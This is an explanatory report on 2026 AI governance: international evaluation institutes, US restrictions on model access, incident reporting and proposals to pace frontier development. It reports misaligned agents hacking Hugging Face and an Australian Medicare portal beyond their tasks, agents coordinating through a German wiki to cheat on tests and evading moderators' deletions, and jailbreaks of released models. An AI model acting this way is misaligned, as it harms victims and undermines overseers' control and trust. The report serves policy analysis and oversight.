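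Two institutes can get different results from the same model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as using different settings or translating a question slightly differently. Many tests also use a second AI model to grade the answers. The grader can misjudge replies in languages it handles badly, so people who speak those languages have to check its work. Joint exercises help institutes find such discrepancies before one of them wrongly reports that a model is dangerous or safe. However, taking part in exercises on older, public models does not give an institute the right to access the next frontier model.

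After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described the change as part of a wider trend, since the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The Trump administration can support measurement more easily than safety, so the change may have helped keep the United States in the network, though no member has said so publicly.

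The network has since met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice. AISI has also produced Inspect, free software for running tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, as do evaluators in the United States. Shared software makes it much easier for one institute to repeat another's test, though some differences between institutes remain.

### The American suspension of June 2026

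When the network was nineteen months old, the United States cut off every other member's access to two of the most capable models. An order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

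The order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor software flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical evidence.

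The restrictions lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The Free Press Journal reported that CAISI had tested the filter.

For institutes abroad, the damage depended on how far their work had progressed. AISI had finished red-teaming Fable 5 before the launch. The EU was worse off, because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos only in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and it lost that offer within days because of the order. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, and it did not have the newer version that was out by then.

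The order also interrupted any foreign testing that was still under way. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reported that some organisations kept the older Mythos Preview, but they could not use it to study the safeguards of Fable 5. Testing after release matters because users keep finding new jailbreaks, and Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

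Washington's concern was reasonable, because a model that helps people find software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. But the order treated a British government tester the same way as a Chinese hacker. Chatham House argues that cutting off allied institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis caused by AI.

### The seventeen days in autumn

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out, and the British government said only that the two continued to work closely together.

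On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*) and said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

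The official's argument resembles the Bletchley agreement, in which each government mainly oversees the testing of models from its own country. It is therefore hard to call the request a breach, but it could prevent any British testing before release. If the American review takes the full 30 days and the company launches as soon as it ends, AISI gets the model no earlier than the public.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the policy after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report. The first withheld model had come out 40 days before the reversal, though AISI tested GPT-6 Astra during that period.

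Narayan was cautious about how long the renewed access would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said in an interview quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". He expected Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset.

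A paper from the University of Surrey advises mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of depending on commercial contracts. This would address the problem that arose in September, when a White House official's request to two companies was enough to obstruct access. A future president could still break such a guarantee, but that would mean breaking a promise to an ally.

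### Secrets, budgets and China

Companies have their own reasons to limit testing abroad. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and giving more institutes access to it raises the risk that details will leak. Outside testers can also cause harm by accident. During an AISI test in July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

Most institutes are much smaller than AISI. Canada's has CA$50 million for five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, which per year is roughly a tenth of what Britain first gave AISI. The computing is cheap. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so twelve would cost about $2,000. Designing a test that a new model will not solve at once is more expensive, because it takes specialists months. A small institute could therefore do a lot by borrowing a range from AISI, if the developer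 gave it access to the model.

The largest gap in the network is China, which has no member institute, and no Chinese company joined the Bletchley agreement. AISI can still test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but only once the weights are public. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

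The US government has left a similar gap. Its planned review before release will cover only closed models, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported in August. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because a flaw found afterwards stays in every copy that people have downloaded.

### What the tests have changed

Some evidence suggests that testing has led to fixes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Their figure comes from the annual report of the government department that runs AISI, and companies do not necessarily fix the flaws that testers find. The return of Fable 5 is a clearer example, because CAISI tested the new filter before Anthropic put the model back on sale. But the government had already taken the model away from foreign users, so Anthropic had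 a strong commercial reason to satisfy the testers.

The government-imposed delays in 2026 came from the United States. Besides the order to Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI executives said the voluntary review promised in the executive order did not exist yet, according to an article on the University of Georgia's website. A government with power over developers can thus delay a model before deciding how to evaluate it. AISI has much more experience of testing models but cannot delay their release.

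Published results have had the most visible effect. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the models' performance a significant step up in capability. It told organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as obsolete. An American company's announcement would have been less credible, since developers benefit when people believe their models are powerful. Organisations in countries without an institute can also protect themselves by acting on the warning.

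This supports the concern of Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If AISI loses access, American users also lose a check on the models they use.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute which depends on developers volunteering "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Britain could require this of any model on sale there, and most developers would probably comply to keep their British customers. But Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so such a law would probably not have covered it.

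## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and how other countries learned of them

Government institutes usually see a model shortly before its release. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened earlier in development, while developers were training models or testing them internally. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had instructed the agents to break in. They were trying to complete tasks that OpenAI had set and went further than the tasks allowed, so these were cases of misalignment.

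A foreign government can respond to such a break-in only if its staff notice it or someone tells them, so how long each warning took to arrive is a fair test of cooperation across borders.

### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. A later study by two American research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were taking a test of hacking skill and went to Hugging Face for material that would help them pass.

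Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and reported that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model powered them. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. The staff used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

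OpenAI had more information but took longer to understand it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw signs of unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what those signs meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings.

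On 19 July OpenAI traced a security alert to its own agents, and the next day it linked them to the attack on Hugging Face. The software developer Simon Willison reconstructed this step from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. According to his *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

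Eight days is fairly quick, but OpenAI had help from the victim, which had noticed the attack, stopped it and published an account before OpenAI knew that anything was wrong. Both companies are also American, so the case provides little evidence about how warnings pass between countries.

The full reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the one by METR and Redwood was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they had a few days at the company's offices and that their work did not cover a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on a developer's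 goodwill for their access and want to keep it. Both reports came too late to serve as a warning, and the week that METR and Redwood examined did not include the June break-in in Australia.

### Australia's Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for Australian Medicare statistics between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (18 June in the United States). It read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" but the incident "very serious".

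On 23 November, the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show where the delays occurred. The table uses the dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), all in Australian time.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
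| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

Australia therefore waited 83 days for notice, or 84 counting from the American date of the break-in, and the public waited 97 days. OpenAI may have found the break-in slightly before 12 August, since the documents show only that its security team had recorded it by then.

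The longest stage was the period before anyone discovered the break-in. OpenAI found it during a review of billions of past agent runs, which the company began after the attack on Hugging Face. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

The 29 days that followed are harder to excuse. OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face midway through this period. In early September, Marles met Sam Altman in California to discuss working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The Australian government received no formal notice until about a week later. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled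 over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he concedes that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

The notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent at 2.42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. A 2024 audit had rated the agency's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

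Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the break-in on 24 September, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He had already complained to Altman about the delay. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) quotes his objection that the notice was "an email sent to just the public mailbox".

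Australian officials accounted for only 14 of the 97 days of delay, and they used part of that time to confirm and fix the flaw.

### Other agents, other victims

The Medicare case was one of many. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents. Each victim could see only its own incident, so only OpenAI could see the pattern. Agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that Albanese did not know of the dozens of other cases when he announced Australia's.

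For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German-language programming wiki as a message board for sharing ways to cheat on their tests, making more than 15,000 edits. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by directing the others to a backup page. A group of independent researchers pieced the story together, and OpenAI confirmed it only after a Reuters report. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

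Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into three organisations, in badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The public learned of the earliest case three to four months after it happened. In October Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Australia got this useful information because a parliamentary committee had summoned the industry to answer questions.

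| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | The victim found the attack itself and learned of OpenAI's role around 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| German-language wiki | About two months, including part of June | – | – | By 7 September, through Reuters |
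| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July |

A dash marks missing information. These gaps matter because without the date of discovery, nobody can tell whether a developer was slow to notice a break-in or slow to disclose it. In the Medicare case, the date became public because a senator asked the government for its emails.

Government testers can also cause such incidents. In AISI's July test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. A notification system would therefore have to cover government testers, including those that governments expect to receive the warnings.

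### Who had to report, and to whom

Nolan points out that no American law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, but it counts a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt here. After the attack on Hugging Face, Democratic congressmen Greg Casar and Pat Ryan asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

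The European Union imposes the strongest reporting duty. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges the developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The time limits Nolan gives, 15 days or two for the most severe cases, come from the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether it arrived on time.

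European law also did not require anyone to notify Australia. Article 55 reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities inside the EU, even when an agent has entered the computers of a government outside it.

Australia had no rule of its own that applied to OpenAI. *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to disclose such incidents. The federal police had not opened a criminal investigation either, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

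A reporting deadline would have shortened only the wait after OpenAI's discovery, not the 54 days before it. If Australia had required notice within 15 days of discovery, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 27 August, two weeks earlier than it actually wrote. A two-day limit would have brought the notice forward by 27 days.

A duty to report break-ins therefore needs to come with a duty to search for them. Searching is expensive. OpenAI said its review was using about 7,000 specialised processors and costing more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the review goes back to November 2025. A smaller developer with capable agents might be unable to afford such a search, and if the law punished only late reports, the developer would have a reason not to search at all.

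### What the existing cybersecurity channels did

Governments already exchange warnings about hacking, and some of the news spread through those channels. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, published *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's own warning. This gave Thai organisations that used the platform an official warning, which ThaiCERT could issue because Hugging Face had made the attack public.

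In Australia the email went to an inbox for security flaws, where it reached technical staff who could fix the problem. Such an inbox suits researchers who have found a flaw but not exploited it. OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used one to enter a government server, and a report like that should also reach the people responsible for national security. Services Australia has analysts on duty around the clock, but staff checked the inbox only once a day. The agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September, five days after the email arrived.

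Australia's national cyber agency is used to issuing warnings. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* reports that the agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, issued more than 4,400 about potentially malicious activity in a year. The directorate's annual report of 27 October listed the "unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" among new threats. A direct message to the directorate in August would probably have got the warning through sooner than an email to Medicare's administrators in September.

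International bodies mostly kept records of the break-ins. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, where *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) appeared on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Such a database helps people study incidents once they are public, but it gives no warning of a break-in that only the developer knows about.

### What Australia intends to change

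Two Australian inquiries have since looked at the problem. The first was a joint parliamentary committee, which sent early advice to Albanese on 12 October. It called for independent experts to work inside the leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). An expert who could see the company's internal records might have alerted the Australian government in August.

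The second was a rapid review by government departments and security agencies. On 10 November Albanese released its 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but did not publish its findings. One recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no starting date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* described the recommendation more strongly, reporting that companies would have to tell the government immediately when their models "go rogue".

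The Australian government intends to legislate in 2027. It also plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials are considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from breaking the law. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting.

The parliamentary committee's final report, out by 24 November according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, makes more than 40 recommendations. The law firm Piper Alderman summarises them in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants clear deadlines for reporting incidents. It suggests that developers that train models abroad could meet the requirement for independent evaluators through the international network of AI safety institutes. That would give the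 network a new job but require the consent of the developer's home country. The US government had delayed even Britain's access to new models that autumn.

The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of what it was required to report, though they could still punish it if they established the facts on their own. The Medicare case shows why this protection is sensible. If the victim is unlikely to notice a break-in, a company that expects punishment for reporting it has a strong reason to stay silent. The protection works only if the penalty for hiding an incident is much heavier than the consequences of reporting it, and if somebody, perhaps an evaluator inside the company, has a realistic chance of discovering what the company hid.

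An Australian law would cover developers that do business in Australia, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which have reason to stay on good terms with the government. It would be hard to apply to a developer with no customers or staff there, although that developer's agents could enter an Australian server just as easily.

### The nuclear precedent

Countries have dealt with a similar problem before. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which now has more than 120 parties.

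The convention covers civil reactors and certain other nuclear activities. If an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country, the state where it happened must act in three steps:

1. It notifies the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the agency, and tells the agency itself.
2. It gives the nature, time and exact location of the accident.
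3. It sends further information as it becomes available.

Every party also names a contact point that is available at all times. The convention imposes no fine on a state that stays silent.

Two of its features would have helped Australia. A permanent contact point would have replaced the public inbox, and the duty to send what one knows first and add the rest later would have ruled out Kwon's reason for waiting. Both require few resources, and neither requires governments to agree about how dangerous AI is or who should control it.

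The comparison with nuclear accidents is otherwise weak, because other countries can detect fallout with their own instruments, as Sweden did. A government that hides a nuclear accident can therefore expect its neighbours to find out within days. An AI agent's break-in may leave traces that only the developer recognises, so there is much less pressure to report it honestly. The nuclear convention can work without penalties partly because countries can detect accidents themselves. An AI convention would have to rely on evaluators, whistleblowers or access to records.

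The nuclear duty also falls on a state that normally knows what its reactors are doing, because it licenses and inspects them. No US law required OpenAI to tell the US government about Medicare. If the United States had signed an identical treaty for AI, it could have complied fully and still told Australia nothing in August. An international duty between governments therefore also needs domestic laws that require companies to report to their governments.

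It is also harder to define what would trigger an AI notice than a nuclear one, because inspectors can measure a release of radiation. OpenAI described the wiki episode as similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for what to report. More than 100 organisations were affected in a few months, so a rule that covered every lapse could bury a serious warning among trivial ones. A narrower rule could start with any unauthorised access to a computer outside the developer's control, whatever the damage. That would have covered the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, but perhaps not the wiki episode, since anyone was free to edit the wiki.

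Publicity can make a computer break-in worse, because other attackers may use the same flaw before the victim has repaired it. Early notice would therefore have to stay confidential until a set publication date. That requires some trust between governments, so it is easier to arrange between the United States and Australia than between the United States and China. Under both the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September and the November 2026 promise to share incidents, a warning could be sent only after a developer had noticed the problem and told someone.

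## The proposal that leading developers slow down together

Faster warnings help a country only after an AI agent has broken in. In the summer of 2026, many of the people who build frontier models called for a way to lower the risk beforehand by slowing development. The proposal depends on companies, and eventually governments, acting together.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported. Almost half worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. 267 signatories withheld their names.

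According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary.

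A company could therefore endorse the letter without delaying anything, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Sam Altman sounded more urgent on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack. He said developers might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

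### Amodei's essay and its three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that it was time to slow down. One reason, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

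Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at this forecast. That is a fair criticism of the date, but the case for caution is based on an attack that has already happened.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn much more from current models. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He wants training to continue, but with companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirming that they have.

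| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each developer | A company can do this alone | In place at Anthropic, pledged by OpenAI |
| Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Rival companies, with government support for some limits | Some safety talks, but no announced limit |
| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | States | Early talks between the United States and China |

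The evaluators also matter for the other two steps, because they could check whether a company was keeping an agreement. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei describes four levels of ambition for the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

By 30 November, Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a hostile account of the plan, developers would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. But Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

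### Who agreed, and to what

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His version would not address either of Amodei's worries, because both concern what happens inside a company before it releases a model. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among the early supporters.

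President Trump refused. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" within three days, and also said that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that sees AI as a race with one large prize has the most to lose by waiting, and it will expect its rival to think the same way.

The companies did slow down somewhat, but separately. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on the next Astra model. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei hoped to gain. Both delays show that a developer can manage a short pause without an agreement, but they provide little evidence about whether it would accept a long one.

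### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the terms. METR's staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

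Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

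METR's terms are better than those Anthropic and OpenAI had sought days earlier. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Amodei had promised in September that there would be no such control. Anthropic said this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic partly solved this by separating the six evaluators from METR's other staff.

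OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Evaluators rely on staff who will talk to them, and one of the dismissed men said his former colleagues were now afraid to do so.

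Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where government examiners work inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI can choose their examiners. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and public grants, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

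The objection applies more strongly to Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator.

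Good access also cannot make up for weak methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. Embedded staff can avoid part of this problem because they can check whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run, which does not require predicting a model's behaviour. Mowshowitz, writing after Amodei's second essay, judged that the pledge had "not entirely survived contact with reality" because neither company was giving outsiders everything an employee could see.

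### Why competitors may not simply agree to wait

Competition normally pushes companies to release better products sooner, so customers may lose if rivals agree to release them later. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and executives who join a cartel can go to prison. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that opponents could describe a joint slowdown as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A good motive is not enough to make an agreement legal, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would endanger public safety.

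Companies can lawfully share a good deal of safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has an agreement under which members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Telling a rival about a new jailbreak doesn't restrict anyone's output. The legal risk begins when two companies discuss when their next models will be ready and agree to wait.

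This distinction explains much of the quarrel over an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one, because his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Antitrust experts told The Indian Express (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*) that existing doctrines allow companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks. They may be right about talks, but a company that relied on that advice to delay a valuable product would be taking a considerable risk. A law on joint research offers only partial protection.

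Federal officials and lawmakers have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust authorities, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts in Congress.

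European law raises a separate obstacle, because an American waiver would not bind the European Commission. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU expressly bans agreements that limit technical development. An agreement can escape the ban if it meets four conditions:

- it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit
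- it contains only restrictions that are indispensable
- it does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Developers could argue that safer AI meets the first two. The last would be difficult to meet if the agreement included every leading developer, although they could still compete on price and service. The Commission has enforced the ban on limiting technical development before. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

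A law that set the pace of development would avoid most of these problems. A company that obeys a legal limit has not made a deal with its rivals, and the limit also covers companies that would never slow down voluntarily. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method. Until legislators act, he wants companies to set voluntary standards, which would require either legal clearance or an agreement modest enough not to need it.

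### The White House accord

Trump offered the companies a national alternative. On 29 September he and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR.

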